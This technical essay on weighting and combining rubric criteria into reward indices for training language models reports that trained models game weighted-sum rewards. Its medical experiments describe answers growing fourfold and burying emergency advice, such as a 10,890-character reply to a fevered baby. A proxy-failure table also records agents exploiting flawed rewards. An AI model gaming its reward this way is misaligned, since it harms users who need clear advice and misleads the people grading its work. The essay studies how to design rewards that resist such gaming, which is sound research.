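A component with a weight of 0.9 can have less influence on training than one with a weight of 0.3. To see why, consider training that maximises the index minus β times the KL divergence. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(I/β), where I is the answer's index, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is large enough to keep the changes small, the average value of component i changes by approximately

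Cov(xᵢ, I)/β = (1/β) Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The covariance of two components measures how far they rise and fall together across the starting model's answers to a prompt. The covariance of a component with itself is its variance. If the components are uncorrelated, the change is wᵢVar(xᵢ)/β, which is the earlier rule with 1/Var(xᵢ) as the cost. A component is easy to raise if the model's answers already vary in it, because training only has to make some existing answers more common.

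Suppose a medical model's score gives a weight of 0.9 to avoiding unsafe medicines and 0.3 to explaining how to lower future risk. If 99% of its answers meet the first criterion and half meet the second, the variances are 0.0099 and 0.25. If the criteria are also uncorrelated, the share of answers meeting the second rises more than eight times as fast as the share meeting the first at the start of training. When all 16 answers in a group avoid unsafe medicines, that criterion doesn't affect how they compare. Its weight is still useful because it would penalise unsafe recommendations if training began to make them more common.

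Correlation can even make a component fall when its weight is positive. If thoroughness has a standard deviation of 2, clarity has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.6, their covariance is −1.2. With weights of 1 each, the formula gives thoroughness a change proportional to 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 and clarity a change proportional to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so optimisation lowers clarity.

Designers often *standardise* components by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example, that would be enough to make both components rise, but it doesn't correct for duplication. If an index has three standardised components with equal weights, two of them correlated at 0.9 and the third independent, each of the near-duplicates rises 1.9 times as fast as the third. A rubric with several criteria that all reward length has this fault. Standardising also weights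 each component by how much it varies in the starting model's answers rather than by how much it matters, and that variation changes during training. Once nearly every answer meets a criterion, its variance shrinks and the remaining training pressure falls on the other components, even though the weights haven't changed.

Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli (2013) proposed a way to measure this gap for published rankings. They defined a component's importance as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were fixed, and found that it often differed from the nominal weight. A developer can run the same check on a few thousand answers from the starting model and repeat it during training.

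The weights can instead be calculated from the data. A common method, *principal component analysis*, picks the weights that make the index vary as much as possible, which can favour noisier measurements. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) gives an example with two measurements of a hidden quantity that has a variance of 1. The measurements add independent errors with variances of 0.5 and 4. Principal component analysis gives the more accurate measurement a weight of 0.26 and the less accurate one 0.97. Standardising the measurements first improves the weights to 0.58 and 0.32. The best weights for estimating the hidden quantity are 0.62 and 0.08, but calculating them requires knowing how large the errors are.

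The same paper distinguishes *reflective* components, which the target causes, from *formative* ones, which make up the target. For example, citing guidelines is reflective because it results from medical knowledge, while telling a patient with chest pressure to call an ambulance is formative because it is part of giving the right advice. A developer can weight reflective components by how precisely they indicate the target before training, but should expect them to become less precise when the model is trained to maximise the score.

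Millimet and Paloyo also prove what they call a near-impossibility result. Researchers often use an index in a multiple regression in place of a quantity they cannot observe. No linear index guarantees consistent estimates of all the coefficients, meaning estimates that approach the true values as the data grow. The weights that would give the right coefficient for the hidden quantity depend on that quantity, so nobody can estimate them, and even those weights would generally leave the other coefficients wrong. For example, a developer might regress doctors' ratings on the index and on answer length to find out whether doctors like length for its own sake. If better answers tend to be longer and the index measures quality imperfectly, the regression will attribute some of the effect of quality to length. The theorem implies that no single set of weights will serve every statistical purpose,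 but it concerns estimation and does not rule out an index that is safe to maximise.

### Faithfulness, noise and resistance to gaming

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) gives a formula for setting weights in recommender systems. These systems rank items such as videos or news stories by a weighted sum of predicted user behaviours (e.g. clicks, likes and shares). The formula uses three properties of each behaviour. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely users are to show the behaviour towards an item they would value on reflection than towards one they would value less. *Noise* is the variance of the system's predictions, which tends to be high for behaviours with little past data. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for the people who make the items to increase the behaviour without improving the items.

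In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention. The predicted level of behaviour j for producer i's item is

yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i),

where v is the item's true value, b the user's bias towards or against that behaviour for that item, ξ the noise and e the effort that the producer puts into manipulation. The system puts the item with the higher weighted sum first, and the user benefits when that is the more valuable item. Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user are

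wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ/σⱼ²,

where VFⱼ is value-faithfulness and σⱼ² the variance of the noise. A behaviour with half the faithfulness of another but a quarter of the variance should get twice the weight. The best weights in Millimet and Paloyo's example follow the same rule. Both measurements there are equally faithful, and the one with an eighth of the error variance gets eight times the weight.

Producers put effort into each behaviour in proportion to wⱼ/aⱼ, where wⱼ is the behaviour's weight and aⱼ is its strategy-robustness, or how hard it is to manipulate. Both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and strategy-robustness doesn't affect the best weights for the user. But the producers would be better off with weights that favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate, since their effort is wasted.

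The cancellation depends on both producers having the same costs and on manipulation leaving the value of their items unchanged. Milli and colleagues note that the result would fail if effort improved the items, and it would also fail if manipulation made them worse. A language model in training has no rival whose gaming offsets its own, and what it does to please the judge may make its advice worse. Resistance to gaming should therefore count in a rubric's weights, even though the formula for users leaves it out.

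To test the formula, the researchers used data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. Users could respond to a post with a like or one of five other reactions. The researchers assumed that a "love" reaction showed one unit of value and that any other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They calculated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. Their weights produced more value, on this definition, than weights based on faithfulness alone or the weights Facebook was using. The top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by fact-checkers, and came from better-quality sites, though the formula included neither outcome. But the researchers re-ranked old links, so publishers could not respond to the new weights. The experiment therefore tests validity in the weaker sense, which is how well the weights agree with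 quality in existing data.

A rubric designer can estimate the same three properties by asking how much more often good answers meet a criterion than bad ones do, how often the judge gives a different verdict on the same answer, and how easily a model could meet the criterion without improving the answer. A company with records of many past experiments can also fit the weights to those experiments' outcomes.

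### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ranked posts for billions of people with hand-set weights, and leaked documents show how it chose them. In late 2017 its users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would prioritise posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found internal memos showing that the company was also motivated by staff fears that people would eventually stop using the site.

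The new index, *meaningful social interactions* or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz on the same leak, describes an internal note from December 2017 on how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The index then multiplied the total by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The two reports disagree about event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give five for a reply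 to an invitation and 30 for a "significant" RSVP.

This was more research than most designers of an index do, but it had two gaps. First, it relied on predicting how much people will post, which is only loosely tied to whether an interaction means anything to them. Second, a comment could count as significant just by having at least five distinct words or symbols, so an insult could earn the same 30 points as a message of condolence. Publishers could easily collect comments by starting an argument.

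The index helped the company's business. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while other material had trouble reaching users. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

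Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their tone. But Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions. In 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

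The company lowered the weights on reactions in steps.

| Period | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

The company also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. After it cut the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not change, so at least by that measure, the company had gained nothing by rewarding anger. In one experiment on a rubric, however, reweighting failed to repair the index.

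Another proposed repair met more resistance. Part of the algorithm favoured posts that were predicted to draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. Reducing this for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and in 2020 staff proposed extending the change. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company was judging repairs to the index by their effect on the index itself, so a change that removed false gains would have looked like a loss.

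Facebook disputed the conclusions people drew from these documents. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that those in the United States had been growing for decades. In a memo about the expected coverage, Facebook added that polarisation had fallen in several countries with high social media use. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working on the problem. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, denied that the company ignored inconvenient research but did not discuss the weights. Stone's point is reasonable, but the weights could have rewarded divisive posts even if Facebook did not cause political polarisation.

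Reason (2021) objected on more technical grounds that "love" had far more influence on the feed than "angry", because the two had the same weight and users clicked "love" about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week against 429 million). This distinction between nominal weight and influence is a fair criticism of headlines about anger. But total clicks do not determine a publisher's incentives. Each "angry" click raised a post's score as much as a "love" click, so a publisher who was better at provoking anger than affection could gain reach by provoking anger, and the extra reach went to posts that were more likely to be false or toxic.

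The documents contain another example of a nominal weight with little effect. Facebook could demote a harmful post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion. A post that scored a billion would still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

### When one score is too few

Facebook's index rose while other things the company measured got worse. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) examines when a set of scores can prevent this. In its example, an agency wants to summarise many hospital performance metrics in a few published scores, knowing that hospitals will try to raise those scores.

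They consider two requirements. The *improvement objective* requires that no metric get worse whenever no score gets worse. The weaker *optimality objective* requires only that a hospital with the best achievable scores be on the Pareto frontier of the metrics.

A single weighted sum can meet the optimality objective, but in general no choice of weights lets it meet the improvement objective. If two metrics can move independently and both have a weight of 1, a gain of 3 on one and a loss of 2 on the other raises the score. Changing the weights changes which trade-offs raise the score, but there will always be some that do. When all the metrics can vary independently, the agency needs as many scores as metrics to keep any metric from falling, so it cannot summarise them.

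The agency can publish fewer scores if some metrics move together. For example, if death rates from COVID and from pneumonia always rise and fall together, it can publish either one. But pneumonia deaths can fall while excess antibiotic use rises, because a hospital might prevent some deaths by giving antibiotics to everyone, so the agency has to publish both. A developer can apply the same test to a rubric by looking for pairs of components where a model could improve one at the expense of the other. Correlations in the starting model's answers are only a first guide, since training may break them.

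Meeting the optimality objective alone gives little protection, because some points on the frontier are terrible. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant that serves as many meals as possible to dissatisfied customers. Where two components can be traded off against each other and the target needs both, the developer should record them as separate scores, even if training uses their sum. Most training algorithms need a single number for each answer, so keeping the scores separate during training requires a different way of combining them, such as setting a minimum level for each.

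## Choosing how the components are combined

In a weighted sum, points from other components can make up for leaving out the ambulance. Stricter aggregation rules can prevent this, but they give many different answers the same score, which leaves the training algorithm less to learn from.

### Five rules and an example

In these formulas each component xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k.

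| Rule | Formula | What can make up for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢxᵢ | Any gain elsewhere, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | Π xᵢ^wᵢ | Gains elsewhere, at a rate that worsens as the failing component nears 0 |
| All-must-hold groups | Σ Wₖ × (product of the xᵢ in group k) | Completing other groups |
| Hard floor | m × Σ wᵢxᵢ, where m is 0 if a vital component is below its floor and 1 otherwise | Nothing, if the component is vital |
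| One overall judgement | The judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score | Whatever the judge accepts |

Suppose a geometric mean gives equal weight to clarity, which scores 0.1, and thoroughness, which scores 0.9. Offsetting a small loss of clarity then requires a gain in thoroughness nine times as large. Even a perfect thoroughness score of 1 would offset only a fall in clarity from 0.1 to 0.09.

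Suppose a checklist for the patient with chest pressure has one vital criterion, the instruction to call an ambulance, weighted 1.0 before rescaling, and nine minor criteria weighted 0.3 each. Answer A meets all nine minor criteria but leaves out this instruction. Answer B includes it and meets three minor criteria. For the grouped rule, the vital criterion shares a group with the three minor ones that B meets, and the other six form two groups of three.

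| Rule | Answer A (no ambulance) | Answer B (ambulance) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Geometric mean, counting a missed criterion as 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Three all-must-hold groups | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hard floor on the ambulance | 0 | 0.51 |
| All ten criteria must hold | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean is useful only for components that the judge scores by degree, and here the verdicts are yes or no. If a missed criterion counts as some small number ε, the mean equals ε raised to the power of the missed share of the weight, so it ranks answers exactly as the weighted sum does. If a missed criterion counts as 0, missing any one criterion makes the whole score 0.

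Only the floor separates the two answers clearly. Grouping puts B only slightly ahead because A still completes two of the three groups. B would also have scored 0 if it had missed any minor criterion in the ambulance group.

A larger weight could also put B ahead. If mentioning the ambulance had a weight above 2.7, the total weight of the minor criteria, every answer that mentioned it would outscore every answer that didn't. But training maximises the average score over many answers, so a model could still make up for mentioning the ambulance less often by meeting more of the minor criteria. With a weight of 3, lowering the chance of mentioning it by ten percentage points reduces the average score by 0.3, which meeting one more minor criterion in every answer would offset.

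Hard floors have the same weakness. Suppose a model mentions the ambulance in 90% of its answers and always meets three of the nine minor criteria. With the floor and the original weights, its average score is 0.46. If it then learns to write long answers that meet all nine minor criteria but mention the ambulance only 70% of the time, its average rises to 0.70. The floor prevents compensation within an answer but not across answers, so a developer using a floor still has to track how often the model fails it.

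### Geometric means in molecule design

Chemists who search for drugs by computer also have to combine several scores into one. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) contains 20 tasks in which a program designs molecules to maximise a score. Ten of the tasks combine properties by a geometric mean and two by an arithmetic mean, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Brown and colleagues explain that a molecule has to meet every requirement at least partly under a geometric mean, but can score well under an arithmetic mean even if it gets zero on one of them.

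In one of the tasks scored with a geometric mean, the goal is a molecule that contains a fragment related to the drug valsartan and has three physical properties close to set values. A molecule with perfect physical properties but no fragment scores 0, while a molecule that has the fragment and scores 0.6 on each property gets 0.68. An arithmetic mean would rank the molecule without the fragment higher, at 0.75 against 0.70.

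In *MOLRGEN*, Formont, Darrin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 128 billion parameters to design molecules that bind to a given protein. Their reward was a geometric mean of property scores, which they chose so that a molecule could not get a high reward by doing well on only some of the properties. A few properties have pass-or-fail thresholds, and because the reward is a geometric mean, failing any one of these reduces it to 0.

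### What strict rules cost in learning signal

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when all the answers get the same reward. Suppose a model meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently, and an answer gets a 0 unless it meets all ten. Only 2.8% of answers meet all ten, so with eight answers per prompt, all eight get a 0 about 80% of the time. If the rule covers a group of three criteria instead, all eight get a 0 only 3.5% of the time.

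*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when the researchers merged a whole medical checklist into one all-or-nothing verdict, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a hard floor with two steps that preserve some signal. They trained a model to answer questions about images and labelled each criterion essential or additional. The reward was a weighted sum, set to 0 if the answer failed one essential criterion or only partly met two. Before applying the floor, they stretched the scores on each criterion so that the answers in a batch differed more, with limits that kept a batch of failures from looking like successes. They also trained only on questions where the starting model sometimes got no credit on an essential criterion. Their best model averaged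 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, against 77.4 for training on the final answer alone. But they changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the floor contributed.

The form of the judge's verdicts also affects how well their sum ranks answers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested how often the sums put a whole batch of answers in the correct order, based on how many criteria each answer truly met. The order was fully correct in 75.3% of batches when the scores reflected the judge's confidence, and in 31.4% when the same scores were converted to yes or no, largely because yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties.

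With confidence scores, a criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the average score of answers that meet it and the average score of answers that miss it. This gap varies between criteria, so two criteria with the same weight can have different influence. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better than rescaling every criterion to the same gap. Even though the researchers used the true labels to rescale, rescaling lowered the share of fully correct orders to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion.

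### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria deserve credit only if another one is met. For example, an explanation of how doctors test for a heart attack is of little use in an answer that never suggests a heart attack, but a weighted sum still gives credit for the explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) calls this false credit. Penalties have the same problem, because an answer should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice.

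Their method has a language model mark the dependencies in each checklist before training. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

p × [s + (1 − s)λ],

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, s is the prerequisite's own adjusted score and λ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether the criterion applies at all. If the judge gives the explanation of tests 0.9 but gives the mention of a heart attack only 0.1, a strong dependency reduces the 0.9 to 0.25. The adjusted scores then enter an ordinary weighted sum.

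They trained two models under three rules that differed only in how they treated dependencies. On 500 cases from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model they trained from Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 with a plain weighted sum, 62.9 with the soft adjustment, and 54.6 with hard gates, which remove all the credit when a prerequisite fails. Hard gates did worse than the plain sum for both models on all three benchmarks in the study.

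Errors by the judge probably explain this. With a hard gate, one mistaken "no" on a prerequisite removes credit that the answer earned. On human-labelled cases, the soft rule kept 65% of the legitimate credit and the hard gates kept 23%. A developer who uses a hard floor should therefore reserve it for criteria that the judge can check reliably.

Writing the condition into the wording of each dependent criterion is simpler, but it gave just over half the benefit of the soft adjustment. Averaged over both models and three benchmarks, rewording raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, and the soft adjustment raised it to 73.3. These are only rubric scores. In a blind comparison, people preferred the soft adjustment's answers in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

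### An experiment that changed only the rule

Combination rules that perform alike on existing answers may still differ when a model is trained to maximise the score. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixed the criteria and the judge's verdicts, then combined them under four schemes of weights and subtotals. The schemes picked the better of two answers 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. However, the study didn't test a scheme that required several criteria to be met together, and it didn't train a model to raise the scores.

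*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the rules under optimisation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, on medical questions with checklists of about 30 criteria. Training ran for 300 steps, with eight answers to each question and a KL penalty only when they were testing one. They repeated each main run three times. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each case, like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

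Training on a weighted sum raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the emergency referral in a long answer.

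The researchers then varied the training one feature at a time. Their own method, *ProRubric*, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. The language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives each group one yes-or-no verdict, and the group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria.

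| 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
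| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Changing the rule raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points without lowering coverage. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only one point, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. The training questions don't seem to be the cause either, because ordinary supervised training on sample answers from the same collection, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

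The test of new weights shows that moderate reweighting failed, but it does not show what a dominant weight would do. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, and gave no weight to formatting items and duplicates. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have held only about 38% of the positive weight. An answer could therefore miss every critical criterion and still make up for it on the others.

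With a weighted sum, a small KL penalty removed most of the gain in coverage and barely protected appropriateness. A larger penalty protected appropriateness mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point. Combining ProRubric with the small penalty worked better: it kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lowered appropriateness by only six points. This suggests that a developer should try the two together.

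### How grouping changes the incentive

Under a weighted sum, the reward for raising the chance of meeting criterion i depends only on wᵢ, which favours easy criteria. The same paper derives the incentive under grouping. If the model meets each criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then for a criterion in group k

∂E[index]/∂pᵢ = Wₖ × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

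To see what this does, put three criteria of equal weight in one group and set their incentives under a weighted sum to 1.

| Criterion | Chance of being met | Incentive in a sum | Incentive in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 0.2 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 0.8 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Lists signs that the condition is getting worse | 0.9 | 1 | 0.48 |

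The incentive is now greatest for the criterion that the model fails most often. Within a group, the incentive for each criterion is inversely proportional to the chance that the model meets it, so a criterion that the model meets a quarter as often as another has four times the incentive. The individual weights no longer matter within the group.

The drawback appears when the model almost never meets the hard criterion. If it mentions the ambulance in 1% of its answers, only 0.7% of its answers complete the group, and about 6% of batches of eight contain a complete answer. The incentive to mention the ambulance is as strong as before, but the model rarely produces a complete answer to learn from.

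The group scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. In one of the paper's examples, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that treats the situation as harmless can still score 0.75 by completing the other three groups. Because each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's old weights, a group with many criteria can outweigh one that matters more. A developer who adopts this method should set the group weights separately or require a minimum score on the vital group.

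The experiments don't show that strict conjunction is the best rule. The judge read each group's criteria together and gave a verdict on the group directly, so even the grouped rule relied partly on the judge's overall impression. A version with four levels of credit per group (36.3) and the single overall score both did about as well as ProRubric. None of the better rules scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

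The overall score is the easiest of these rules to adopt because it needs no grouping or rewriting. But it doesn't record which criteria an answer failed, and no formula shows how it trades one criterion off against another. Judges that give one overall score also tend to reward length and style, which is one reason developers turned to checklists.

### How far the results reach

Every model trained on a rubric reward in the medical experiment ended below the untrained model on appropriateness. Grouping and the overall score recovered 32% to 38% of the loss. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The paper describes the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that meet few of the checklist's criteria. That trade is good only if meeting more criteria helps patients, and the study didn't measure patient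 outcomes.

The scores also come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On cases that physicians had labelled, it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it did worse on complex responses. Two other judges also rated the weighted-sum model below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Judges disagreed about ProRubric when they compared answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

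Results differed in other fields. The researchers gave 200 prompts per field to models trained for that field and scored the answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids needless material.

| Field | Change after training on a weighted sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
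| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better in all four fields, but the paper has no settled explanation for the gain in writing. Part of the fall in medicine may come from criteria that an answer can satisfy by mentioning something without analysing it. An audit of edited answers had found such criteria before training. In science, where criteria ask for derivations, regrouping the criteria in their original wording recovered only 2.6 points, against 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups, so the wording mattered there too. The science rubrics also had far fewer criteria than the others, and four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's structure.

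The general criteria penalise added material, but added material isn't always a fault. ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9 for the 4B models) on a benchmark of research questions that rewards wide coverage. A weighted sum may be the right rule when each extra item makes the answer more valuable.

### Compensation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important kinds of failure. If they are right, the medical model buried its advice because no criterion penalised doing so, and the remedy is to add the missing criteria. The other explanation is that the weighted sum let points for extra material offset the failure.

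To separate the effect of the combining rule from that of missing criteria, an experiment has to change one while keeping the other fixed. Grouping the criteria without rewording them is the cleanest test of the rule because it adds no requirements. Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, so missing criteria cannot be the whole explanation. The overall score is weaker evidence, since a judge asked for a general verdict may mark an answer down for faults that the checklist doesn't mention. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements, though removing them led to a drop of only 2.3 points.

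The researchers also tried keeping the rule and adding one criterion to every checklist. This criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Rule | Appropriateness, original criteria | Appropriateness, one criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion helped about as much as regrouping did, and the two gains were mostly additive, so both accounts seem to be partly right. In both, the model trades a clear and prominent decision for material that raises the weighted sum. A developer can weaken the incentive to do this by adding the missing criterion to the index or by reducing how much the extra material raises the score.

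The added criterion would probably help less in practice than it did in this experiment. It measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' held-out criteria, so the researchers had in effect put part of the test into the training reward, and they don't count it as part of their method. A developer who doesn't already know what the reward is missing would find it harder to write such a criterion. Changing the combination rule doesn't require that knowledge. Even with both changes, however, appropriateness stayed at least ten points below the untrained model's.

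## Testing the index before training

Once a developer has chosen the components, weights and aggregation rule, the index is a fixed procedure for scoring answers, so it can be tested before any model is trained to maximise it. The cheapest test uses answers and ratings the developer already has. The most expensive needs thousands of new answers and experts to read the highest-scoring ones.

### Correlation with the target

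The usual first test is to have experts rate a sample of answers and then correlate their ratings with the index. As explained earlier, Laidlaw and colleagues require a reasonable proxy to correlate positively with the target under a reference policy, which for a language model is normally the model before training. If I is the index and T the target, the correlation is

r = E[(I − μ_I)(T − μ_T)] ÷ (σ_I σ_T),

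where the average E, the means μ and the standard deviations σ all describe the reference policy's behaviour.

The researchers measured r in five settings and found it positive in each. They then trained policies on the proxies without constraining them to stay near the reference policy. In every setting, the true reward ended below the reference policy's, an outcome the researchers define as reward hacking.

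| Setting | Fault in the proxy | True reward, reference policy | True reward after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Blood glucose | Puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | Uses a small learned reward model, where a larger one stands for the truth | 16.4 | 9.2 |
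| Robot watering tomatoes | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Three of these settings came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a correlated index fails. It does show that a positive r isn't enough to establish that an index will stay valid when a model is trained to maximise it.

A pooled correlation can also mislead because some questions are easier than others. Suppose every answer to an easy question gets a high index and a high rating, and these differences between questions account for half the variance in both the index and the ratings. The pooled correlation will then be 0.5 even if the index is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Training with GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the developer should calculate the correlation within each question and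 then average the results.

### What a correlation of 0.71 is worth

Suppose the target and an independent error each follow a standard normal distribution, and the index is their sum. The correlation between index and target is then 1/√2, or 0.71. A developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest index. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The index has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the kept answer's index is on average about 4.6 above the mean. Half of that gain is error, so the answer's target value is about 2.3 above the mean. Choosing by the target itself would have given a gain of 3.2.

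Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this calculation to normal errors that are correlated with the target. If the target has variance a, the error has a smaller variance b, and their covariance is c, the target's share of the gain under strong selection is

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between the target and the index. So if the two are jointly normal and positively correlated in existing data, the target keeps rising no matter how strong the selection on the index is.

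The correlation still shrinks among the selected answers. In the example above, it falls from 0.71 among all answers to 0.30 among the top 1%, because those answers have similar index scores and differ mostly in their errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term *benign* for this case, in which the index becomes less informative but the target still improves. A weak correlation among top answers is therefore not enough reason to reject an index.

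### Rare, large errors

The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, the target could stay the same while the judge scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The error on the remaining answer is equally likely to raise or lower its score. Its size is at least 18.3, and the chance that it exceeds a larger size s is (18.3/s)³. Across all answers, the error then has a variance of 1, so the correlation is still 0.71.

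| Answers searched | Target of the winner, normal errors | Target of the winner, rare gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

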